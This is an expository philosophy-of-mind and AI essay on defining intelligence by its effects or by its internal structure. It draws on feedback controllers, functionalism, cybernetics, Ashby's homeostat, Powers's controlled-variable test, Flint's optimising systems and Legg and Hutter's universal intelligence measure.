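# Defining intelligence by its effects or by its internal structure

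## The question and the distinctions it needs

A functional definition of intelligence identifies intelligent systems by what they bring about, whatever is inside them. A structural criterion identifies them by their components, how those components are organised or the processing they carry out. Psychologists and philosophers argued over the choice for most of the twentieth century. The argument has returned with AI systems whose output often matches human output although their machinery differs from a brain. The choice is difficult partly because "structure" and "function" each have more than one meaning. A device with three parts is enough to distinguish these meanings.

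### A controller with three parts

A sensor, a comparator and a heater have the job of keeping a room near a set temperature. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room falls short, and let an open window add 1 to x at each time step. The sensor reads the temperature. The comparator subtracts the reading from the set temperature and passes the difference to the heater. The heater, which otherwise runs at a steady baseline, turns up far enough to remove half the shortfall:

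x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 − 0.5x(t)

Starting at zero, x climbs to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and settles at 2, where the heater removes the one degree that the window adds. This is a closed loop, in which a system's actions change what it senses, which in turn changes its actions. The control is imperfect because x never returns to zero, but the room stays within two degrees of its target while the window is open.

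Now swap the leads at the comparator's output, so that a shortfall turns the heater down. The rule becomes x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + 1, and every error enlarges the next one. Or cut the wire, so that the heater stays at its baseline and x grows by 1 a step. (The arithmetic is idealised: a real heater has a maximum, and it cannot go lower than off.)

| Arrangement | x after steps 1, 2 and 3 | x after step 10 |
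|---|---|---|
| Corrective feedback | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | just under 2 |
| Comparator output reversed | 1, 2.5, 4.75 | about 113 |
| Wire cut | 1, 2, 3 | 10 |

All three rows have the same parts but differ in capability, meaning what a system can reliably achieve under stated conditions, whether or not it is doing so now. Capability depends jointly on the properties of the parts and their arrangement. If the correctly wired device had a heater that responded with two and a half times the shortfall, the rule would become x(t+1) = 1 − 1.5x(t). Starting from 1, x would go to −0.5, 1.75 and then −1.625, swinging ever more widely about its target.

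### What "structure" and "function" can mean

"Structure" can mean a system's parts, their arrangement (how they connect, what passes between them and in what order), or the process they carry out. Switching off a heating controller stops the process but leaves the parts and their arrangement unchanged. A caretaker with a thermometer and a radiator valve could carry out the same process, removing half the temperature shortfall at each step, with none of the controller's parts.

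Philosophers of biology draw similar distinctions. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart's parts include four chambers and four valves. Their operations are the contraction and relaxation of the chambers and the blocking of backward flow by the valves. The organisation includes the spatial arrangement of the parts and the timing of the operations. Timing matters because chambers that contracted in the wrong order would pump badly even if the muscle were healthy.

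Someone who says intelligence depends on structure might mean that it requires neurons, a certain pattern of connections, or a certain kind of computation. The example of the reversed leads refutes the claim that a system's parts alone determine what it can do, but not the claim that its process does, because reversing the leads also changed the process.

"Function" can also mean either a thing's effects on the world or its causal role inside a system. In the first sense, anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008). In the second sense, a part or state is defined by what causes it and what it causes. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007) gives the example of a valve-lifter, which is whatever lifts the valves in an engine with a certain organisation. "Camshaft" is a structural term for one kind of device that does this. A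 mechanic can recognise a mousetrap without opening it, but has to know something about the surrounding engine to identify a valve-lifter.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) gives the standard account of causal-role function, on which a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise plays no part in that explanation. The controller's comparator performs the same subtraction in the working device and in the reversed one, but it has the function of correcting errors only in the working device, because the reversed device has no capacity for correction that the subtraction could help explain.

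Millikan (2021) presents another notion alongside Cummins's, the "proper function", which is roughly the effect that explains why things of a kind were reproduced. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has pumping as its proper function. The notion is therefore useful in biology but a poor guide to capability, which is what the heart can do now.

### Defining, measuring and explaining

Defining intelligence, measuring how much of it a system has, and explaining how the system achieves it are separate tasks, and a criterion can be good for one and poor for another. For example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a good measure of temperature but not a definition of it. In a gas, temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, which explains how the gas behaves. But this would fail as a general definition because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple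 Realizability*, temperature is a different quantity in a solid and another in a plasma, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature.

In *The nature of mental states*, Hilary Putnam (1975) draws a related distinction between how people know that others are in pain, what pain is, and what the concept of pain means. Similarly, a cook can know that the stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist, even though heat may be the motion of molecules.

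Measuring a capability is different from defining it, but the two are easily confused. Observers ascribe beliefs and desires on the evidence of behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* calls it "a short and in some ways appealing step" from there to the claim that believing consists in behaviour. The controller shows what can go wrong. If the window is closed and the room starts at its set temperature, all three arrangements produce the same record, x = 0 at every step, although only one of them can regulate anything. A functional definition can avoid this mistake by referring to what the device would do under a range of disturbances. Any record of what the device has done is then only evidence that it has the capability.

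AI research has a current example of the slide from measuring to explaining. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning a large language model on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, containing more than ten million human decisions, and presented it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that a good match is unsurprising when a model is trained to reproduce human responses, and that many different internal organisations could produce the same match. They call the inference from matching performance to matching mechanism the "ascription fallacy". They also tested other language models on a standard reward-learning task. These models had no training on the task and received only retrieved information about its structure, but they fitted the human data about as well as Centaur,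 with differences that in some cases were not statistically significant. This is decent evidence that behavioural fit does not single out a mechanism, though it does not count against Centaur's ability to predict behaviour.

Explaining something is also different from defining it. To explain why x settles at 2, an engineer has to describe the loop. Saying that a device holds the temperature because it is a regulator explains nothing, even if holding the temperature is all it takes to be a regulator. Bechtel and Abrahamsen make the same complaint about laws in biology. They point out that a law that cells make at most three molecules of ATP, which stores their energy, for each oxygen molecule consumed in the last phase of respiration would summarize many cases without explaining why the ratio holds. But the wiring doesn't have to be part of the definition just because it is needed for the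 explanation, since a device that works differently, such as a bimetallic strip on a gas valve, can also regulate a room's temperature.

Cummins adds a reason to explain intelligence in particular by its internal structure. Analysing a capacity into the capacities of parts is most worthwhile when the parts are much less sophisticated than the whole, do a different kind of thing, and must be organised in a complex way to produce the whole's capacity. A brain's capacity to solve logic problems plainly needs such an analysis, because its cells cannot solve them, while a bell's capacity to ring hardly needs one.

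### Behaviourism, functionalism and multiple realisability

Much of the debate about defining mental capacities by their effects began with behaviourism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* summarises the psychologist John B. Watson's 1913 manifesto as proposing that psychologists give up introspection and study the "behavioral manifestations of intelligence" instead. Watson was proposing a method for psychology, whereas analytical behaviourism, a later philosophical doctrine, is about what statements about the mind mean. On this view, to say that Amelia is thirsty is to say that she would tend to drink if someone offered her water.

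Two objections seriously damaged behaviourism. First, translations of mental terms into behavioural dispositions keep needing further mental terms. For example, a person who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if she knows what it is and does not have a stronger desire to lose weight. Second, Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have all the behavioural dispositions of people who do not. Block considers this case decisive against behaviourism. For pain it probably is, since hidden pain is easy to imagine. It is much less clear what intelligence would be without any disposition to behave intelligently, or what could be missing from a system that performs well under every condition. Block later designed a hypothetical machine that takes its replies from a vast stored list, or lookup table, to show vividly how such a system might lack intelligence.

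Functionalism in the philosophy of mind grew out of these failures. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning its relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of pain, defined as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing. Unlike behaviourists, who treated mental states as mere dispositions, functionalists treat them as real causes inside the system.

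Block's example is a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. In state S1, a nickel only moves the machine to state S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke. The same input has different effects depending on the state, so a description of the machine has to mention its states. It doesn't have to mention what realises them, since S1 and S2 could be gears, relays or anything else that stands in the right relations.

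The word "functionalist" can mislead here because it has two uses. Functionalists about the mind identify mental states by the causal organisation inside a system, not by its outward effects alone. Their criterion is therefore structural, though it ignores what the system is made of. Many AI researchers use the word differently. Da Pelo and colleagues call most current AI systems "functionalist" because they match human output by other internal means. A follower of Putnam would deny that matching output is enough to show that two systems share a mental state.

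The main argument for ignoring materials is multiple realisability, the possibility that different internal structures produce the same function. Putnam pointed out that if pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be in that state whenever they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. He added that the theory was meant to cover every psychological state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus. Memory may be an actual case, since humans rely on the hippocampus for it and bees on their mushroom bodies, an example given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

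David Lewis replied that identities can be relative to a kind of creature. Pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number changes from week to week even though each week has only one. Others doubt that multiple realisation is as common as Putnam assumed. Experimenters produced one apparent example by redirecting the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, after which the animals could still see to some extent. Critics answer that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. On their reading, the case suggests that only a fairly narrow range of structures can perform a given function. Putnam conceded that octopus and mammal eyes, which evolved from different kinds of cells, ended up with virtually identical structures.

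Multiple realisability supports functional definitions of intelligence only against criteria that require particular materials. It does not count against criteria of organisation or process, because functionalists hold that a human and an octopus in pain have the same organisation or process in common. Putnam thought that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

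### The positions and the points in dispute

Some theorists define intelligent or purposive systems by their effects, such as the loops they close with their environment or how well they perform across many environments. Others hold that a system that performs correctly through the wrong internal processing would not be intelligent. Still others define such systems by their components or by how those components are organised. Each side has a characteristic way of going wrong. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes how functionalists accuse behaviourists of "liberalism", ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. They bring the opposite charge, chauvinism, against those who equate mental states with human brain states.

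People can agree on every observation and still disagree about which description of a system matters. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show this for consciousness, which they treat as distinct in principle from intelligence. They distinguish five levels of functional description: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the credence that one can be conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how the assessor reads the evidence and which level she considers critical. They warn that these figures show how sensitive the credence is to assumptions and are not empirical estimates.

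For intelligence, four points divide the parties, and the controller has a simple version of each.

In the controller, the same set of parts does not always give the same capability. Whether it does in brains, teams of people and trained AI models is an empirical question. The answer depends on how far the whole's performance is just the sum of what the parts contribute. The philosopher William Wimsatt gave conditions for when a whole is such a sum.

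Does competence require a system to have a particular internal structure? The corrective controller holds x at 2, although nothing inside it records the strength of the draught. To hold x at exactly zero, the heater would have to supply one extra degree at every step with no shortfall to drive it, so something in the device would have to be set to the strength of the draught. Agent theorists have proved theorems about whether, in general, better performance requires more internal structure of this kind, up to a world model (information from which the consequences of actions can be predicted).

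Knowing how a system works inside can help predict its behaviour in conditions that haven't been tested. An engineer who has only a week's temperature log from a room with a one-degree draught can guess how the device would cope with a five-degree draught. If the engineer also knows the wiring and the heater's response, they can calculate that x would settle at 10, as long as the heater is powerful enough. Inspecting a brain or a large AI model seldom allows such an exact prediction, and it is debatable whether inspection adds anything that further testing would not.

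Before judging whether a system has a capability, we have to decide what counts as part of the system and what counts as its environment. This division is the system boundary. A thermostat's comparator cannot keep a room warm by itself. The control loop runs through the room, so changing the insulation affects the result just as changing the wiring does. Putnam met the boundary problem when he stated his hypothesis about pain. He added a clause excluding any system whose parts separately have the relevant organisation, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. A similar difficulty arises when an AI model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts, because a test score then measures the performance of the model and the harness together.

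## Defining a system by the loops it closes with its environment

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s. Its founders wanted to explain what makes behaviour purposeful without referring to what the system is made of, and their answer was the closed loop. This is an account of purpose rather than intelligence, but anyone who defines intelligence as skill at reaching goals must also say which systems have goals.

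### Purpose as negative feedback

The classic statement is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) propose to study any object by its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and by how that output depends on its input (the outside events that modify it). They deliberately leave out its structure and internal organisation. They call this method "behavioristic" and contrast it with "functional" analysis, the study of internal organisation. This is close to the reverse of current usage, since what they call behavioristic would now be called functional.

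They then divide behaviour in several steps. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which a soaring bird does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement isn't purposeful in this sense because it has no final condition to reach. They call a machine intrinsically purposeful if it has such a condition, as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does.

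The torpedo works by negative feedback. The remaining error controls its steering, and signals from the target check any movement that would overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues call only this kind of purposeful behaviour "teleological". They also allow purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a frog striking at a fly too fast for any signal from its eyes to correct the stroke. This seems to conflict with their remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, though the frog presumably needs a signal from the fly to take aim.

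An outside observer can tell the two kinds apart by interfering. A machine that steers by a lamp's light and a machine aimed at the lamp in advance will both hit the lamp if it stays still. If the lamp moves after launch, only the machine that steers by its light will still hit it.

Feedback can also be predictive. An amoeba only follows a source, whereas a cat chasing a mouse extrapolates the mouse's path and runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggest that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction while humans can reach quite high ones, so their classification includes a rough scale of ability.

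They left organisation out of the definition but still used it in explanations. A badly damped loop overshoots further with each correction, as the room controller did when its heater responded too strongly. They saw the same pattern in patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, and proposed that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They denied that materials decide which class a thing belongs to. The same broad classes of behaviour cover organisms and machines, even though organisms consist largely of colloids and machines of metal, and the fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second while a machine can carry a million or more. Like multiple realisability, this argument counts against criteria based on materials but not against those based on organisation,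 since a torpedo and a cat may both contain an error-correcting circuit.

### Ashby's homeostat

The torpedo's engineers had to wire its loop correctly. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a system could arrive at a working loop that nobody had wired in, and in the 1940s he built a machine, the homeostat, to show one way. He started from *essential variables*, quantities such as body temperature that must stay within limits for an organism to survive. An *ultrastable* system protects them with two feedback loops. The first is the ordinary loop between the system and its environment. The second acts only when an essential variable crosses a limit, and it then abruptly changes the first loop's settings. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* describes the machine as changing its structure in steps until it hits on a behaviour that keeps the variable within bounds.

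A one-variable version needs only arithmetic. Let *y* have limits of −10 and 10, and let each value of *y* be *a* times the previous value. Whenever *y* is out of bounds, the device draws a new *a* at random and uses it for three steps before checking again.

- With y at 1 and a at 2, y goes to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, which is over the limit.
- The device draws a = −1.5. Now y goes to −24, 36 and −54, so this setting fails too.
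- It draws a = 0.5. Now y goes to −27, −13.5 and −6.75, which is within bounds. The search stops and y shrinks towards zero.

If an experimenter then changes the environment so that every effect is four times as strong, the multiplier becomes 2. The next small disturbance grows until it crosses a limit, and the search begins again. According to Di Paolo (2006), Ashby expected to find such an arrangement in living things because many organisms meet frequent small impulses to their main variables and also occasional step changes in their parameters. The first loop deals with the impulses, and the second with the step changes.

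The homeostat supports a functional definition in one respect. Nothing in the device specifies the value 0.5, and any multiplier between −1 and 1 would work. Two copies may settle on different values, so a description of their final wiring would miss what they have in common. But the capability also depends on the device's structure. A device with only the first loop, fixed at 0.5, would behave just like the ultrastable one until the environment changed, and would then fail permanently.

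Organisation also affects how long the search takes. Suppose that twenty units each have an even chance of drawing a workable setting. If one failure forces all twenty to draw again, success takes about a million rounds on average. If each unit can keep a setting that works, it takes about six. Ashby's own design works on a small scale. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* reports simulations in which it kept a mobile robot within range of a single lamp, but Battle's *Ashby's mobile homeostat* reports that adding units lengthened the time taken. Random rewiring therefore proves that adaptation needs no foresight, but it is a poor model of how a brain with billions of cells adapts. Ashby also thought that success constrains a regulator's internal structure. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must share the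 form of what it regulates.

### The Test for the Controlled Variable

An observer who meets an unfamiliar system doesn't know which variables, if any, it is regulating. The control theorist William T. Powers devised a procedure for finding out, the Test for the Controlled Variable. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, lists nine steps, which come down to these:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
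2. Disturb it by various amounts and in various directions.
3. Predict how far each disturbance would move it if no control system were acting.
4. Measure how far it actually moves. If it moves about as far as predicted, drop the guess and try another.
5. If it moves much less, look for whatever is opposing the disturbance.
6. Look for the means by which the system senses the variable, and block it. If control continues, that was the wrong sensor.

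Powers illustrated the procedure with a computer game. A person watches three cursors, each drifting left and right under its own invisible disturbance, and chooses one to hold still with a handle that moves all three at once. If H is the handle's position and D1, D2 and D3 are the disturbances, the cursors are at D1 + H, D2 − H and D3 + H. Suppose the handle is at 0, −11, −19 and −6 at four moments in a run, with the disturbances given below (the numbers are invented).

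| Cursor | Position if the handle had stayed at 0 | Actual position | Predicted range | Actual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 12, 20, 5 | 0, 1, 1, −1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 5, 9, −3, −14 | 5, 20, 16, −8 | 23 | 28 |
| 3 | 10, 2, −8, 4 | 10, −9, −27, −2 | 18 | 37 |

Cursor 1 moved a tenth as far as its disturbance alone would have moved it, while the other two moved further than predicted, so the player is evidently controlling cursor 1. Covering that cursor with a strip of cardboard would complete the test, because the player should then be unable to control it.

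In real runs, Powers found a typical correlation of about 0.1 between the handle and the cursor under control, and of 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance. The correlation with the cursor is low, even though the player can see the cursor and not the disturbance, because good control removes nearly all the cursor's variation, and what remains is too small and irregular to correlate with anything. An observer who used correlation to find the cause of the player's movements would pick the disturbance and dismiss the cursor. Powers concluded that the life sciences had been using the wrong model of behaviour altogether. His experiment shows only that correlating stimulus with response is a bad way to find causes inside a tight loop. It cannot show how much of human behaviour consists of such loops, because the experimenter asked people to hold the cursor still.

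The first guess about which variable a person is controlling often has to be revised. The player might be keeping cursor 2 level with cursor 1 wherever the pair drifts, or moving a cursor back and forth in a steady rhythm, and neither the alignment nor the rhythm appears in a record of single positions. *Just Following Instructions* describes a demonstration in which a person seems to be controlling the size of a disk on a screen. When the surrounding disks also vary, it becomes clear that the person is controlling the relation between the target disk and its surroundings.

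The sixth step does not depend purely on effects. Powers imagines someone pushing a statue that refuses to tip. An iron rod propping it from behind would explain this, and a rod is not a control system. In his story, the base tilts to meet each push, and the observer suspects a nearby photocell, but covering it only turns on the floodlights. The real sensors are strain gauges in the base, and when they are disconnected, the statue tilts. For Powers, resistance to disturbance is evidence of control, but nothing counts as a control system until the observer has found a sensor. This criterion is structural, though modest, because the sensor can be made of anything.

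### Optimising systems

The definitions so far all begin with an object that acts on its surroundings. Alex Flint, who writes on the foundations of AI safety, does not separate the two. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to evolve towards a small *target configuration set* from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The system includes whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on. When a house is being built, the system includes the builders, the materials and the site. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. Robustness, in Flint's sense, depends on how many dimensions of the system an outsider can perturb, and by how much, before the system stops evolving towards the same target.

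Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate z and repeatedly moves z a little way down the slope of (z² − 2)², which is lowest where z² = 2. With a step size of 0.05, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39. If the estimate is overwritten with 1.8 while the program is running, the next two values are 1.35 and 1.40. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a value were changed this way. A small negative estimate moves towards minus the square root of two, and an estimate of exactly zero never moves, so fewer starting points work than Flint suggests when he allows any number.

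Flint takes the example of a bottle cap from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. The cap is not an optimiser under Flint's definition, because the target set (all the water inside the bottle) is the same as the basin. Nothing converges, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. A definition based only on how unlikely the outcome is might count the cap as an optimiser, because the cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny fraction of those that would otherwise be possible.

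A ball in a valley is harder to classify. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, so Flint accepts it as an optimising system, though a weak one, since a barrier halfway down would stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, and Flint sees a continuous gradient of robustness between the two cases. The older definitions would probably exclude the ball because they set requirements for the object itself. Rosenblueth and colleagues would presumably call its behaviour passive because it has no energy supply, and Powers would find no sensor. Flint's definition has no such requirements, so it includes the ball. *Defining optimization* raises this as a general difficulty, since most attempts at a definition will cover every system with an attractor, although people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive.

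The same source considers the objection that targets are trivial, because one could claim that whatever a system ends up doing is exactly what it was optimising for. Perturbing the system answers this objection fairly well. Billiard balls always come to rest somewhere, but if someone moves a ball mid-run, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so no particular arrangement was the target.

Flint's definition would also be too narrow as a definition of intelligence. A program that finds a function's minimum by algebra, in a single pass, makes no series of corrections, and overwriting one of its intermediate results would spoil the answer. Yet it does the same job as the square-root program, arguably in a cleverer way. Flint says that a network that identifies faces in images is an AI system but not an optimising system. So he isn't offering a definition of intelligence, and anyone who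 used his account as one would have to explain why a good answer counts for less when a program produces it in a single pass.

### From a thermostat to a mind

A thermostat closes a loop, but few people would call it intelligent in the way a person is. The natural response is to treat intelligence as a matter of degree. A person controls far more variables than a thermostat, against a wider range of disturbances, and towards goals that may be years away.

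The biologist Michael Levin has built a scale from the last of these differences. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) uses "goal" as control engineers do, to mean a state of affairs that a feedback system acts to bring about. He proposes defining any agent by the boundary in space and time of the events it can measure, model and try to affect, and he calls the region inside this boundary the agent's cognitive "light cone". A thermostat's cone would cover one room and the next few minutes, while the cone of someone planning a pension extends several decades.

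Levin's evidence that the scale applies to things without brains comes from embryos and regenerating animals. Much of it follows the form of Powers's test. When experimenters displace the organs of a tadpole's face, the eyes and jaws travel along unusual paths and stop once they have formed a largely normal frog face. A tail grafted to a salamander's flank slowly turns into a limb. Levin infers that groups of cells pursue targets, such as the shape of a face, that no single cell could specify. The experiments are good evidence that the end state resists disturbance. It is less clear whether "goal" is the right word for that state or just another word for an attractor. Levin judges such words by whether they improve prediction and control in the laboratory.

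The light cone can rank a simple system above a more intelligent one. A program that keeps a geostationary satellite in position for fifteen years regulates something 36,000 kilometres away, but it manages only a handful of variables, in only one way. A mouse has a much smaller cone and is surely more intelligent. Distance, duration, number of variables and range of disturbances don't always increase together, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Unless one system exceeds another on all four, their ranking depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

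Robustness alone gives odd results too. Flint notes that a tree can draw on resources in a great variety of settings and can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base, and he judged in 2020 that no machine could match it in either respect. Few people would infer that trees were more intelligent than those machines. A tree is extremely good at reaching one kind of target. Flint's notion of *retargetability* comes closer to describing what the tree lacks. A small change to a robot's memory can give it a new goal, while changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells. Measuring retargetability this way requires changing the system's internals, but with a person or a dog we can instead give them a new task and see what happens.

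### Goals and the observer

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour by how someone may interpret it and admitted that their wording was vague, but they also described some machines as intrinsically purposeful. Later writers have tended to choose between these two views. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chose interpretation. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance towards a system predicts what it will do by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. If the predictions are reliably good, Dennett holds that the system has those beliefs and desires, and that there is no deeper fact to discover. Levin describes his own approach as a version of the intentional stance that extends beyond brains and behaviour.

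Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), argues that whether a system has a goal depends on the observer as well as the system. On his account, a system has a goal for those who understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. A thermostat therefore has a goal for the householder, who thinks of it as keeping the room warm, but not for the repairer, who thinks about its contacts and springs.

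This makes intelligence depend on the observer, which many people will find unacceptable. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the thermostat would lose any intelligence it had as soon as its owner learned to repair it. People who could still do everything they had done before would become less intelligent as neuroscientists understood the brain better.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that goals exist only relative to an observer's knowledge, but not against the weaker claim that observers choose which variables to ask about. Someone had to decide to record cursor 1, but nobody decided that it would move 2 units when its disturbance alone would have moved it 20. According to Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, Ashby combined the same two ideas, stressing that the location of a system's boundary is arbitrary and up to the observer while treating the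 system's attributes as physical realities. Dennett also resisted the conclusion that goals exist only in the observer's view. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone and never think of people as having beliefs. They could foresee a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he placed an order, but would miss the fact that a great many other movements would have placed the same order, which is true whether or not anyone finds it useful.

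Experiments can likewise help settle many disputes about which goal a system has. A heating system normally keeps both the temperature of the room and the reading of its sensor steady. If someone holds a candle near the sensor, the heater turns down, the room cools, and the reading drifts back towards its set value, which shows that the system controls the reading. The choice between two descriptions is a matter of taste only if no possible disturbance could distinguish them. It is harder to settle by experiment where an agent's boundary lies, and some theorists hold that agency itself depends on the frame of reference.

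## Defining intelligence by performance across many environments

Mice and people seem more intelligent than a tree or a satellite's control program because they can do well in many more situations. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned this idea into an equation. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

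### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent is a policy, a rule that maps everything it has observed so far to its next action. The designer of the environment sets the agent's goal by deciding what earns reward, as an animal trainer does with food, so nobody has to work out what goal the agent already has. But an agent may do badly only because it never found out what the task was, a problem also familiar from research on animals.

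In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Even in a finite collection equal weights can be useless, since the "no free lunch" theorems show that no method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter therefore give simple environments more weight. The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces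 it, and each additional bit halves the weight. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in μ, its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects 10 is reasoning well, so a good measure should reward it on average, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer. It is still the intelligent answer if the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it,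 although a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by saying "no".

The equation ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it plays one complex game superbly and can do nothing else. A basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed scores higher, because many environments contain regularities it can exploit. A learner that also plans ahead scores higher still. For example, suppose an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and earns sixteen times what resting would have earned on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

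### Why Legg and Hutter leave internals out

The slide example shows how foresight can raise an agent's score without anyone looking for it inside the agent. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to understanding, creativity and consciousness. If understanding improves performance in some well-defined environment, Υ already accounts for it, because the sum covers every such environment. If it makes no measurable difference anywhere, they consider it irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. The first half of this argument depends on how many environments the sum covers, since a test with only a few tasks could easily miss the situations in which understanding matters.

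They also leave out efficiency. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. It also wouldn't make sense to deny that a machine was intelligent just because it ran on a newly discovered, vastly more powerful kind of computer.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity that would allow a program to compress it, and nobody can check for every possible regularity. But if mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if researchers defined intelligence as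 a high score on a particular benchmark, someone could build a system that scored highly without being intelligent.

Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by generating environments from random programs, running the agent in each, and weighting its scores by program length. Legg and Veness worked on this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that building a practical test this way is not straightforward. The measure still serves as an ideal. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

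### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines to choose from.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, and on another machine they are 5 and 3 bits long.

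| Reference machine | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 and K = 5 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.116 | 0.094 |
| K = 5 and K = 3 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.041 | 0.141 |

A leads on the first machine and B leads on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Switching reference machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because any reference machine can run another's programs with a translator. For many purposes, a difference of 20 bits is trivial when the program is a million bits long. But Υ uses K as an exponent, so 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

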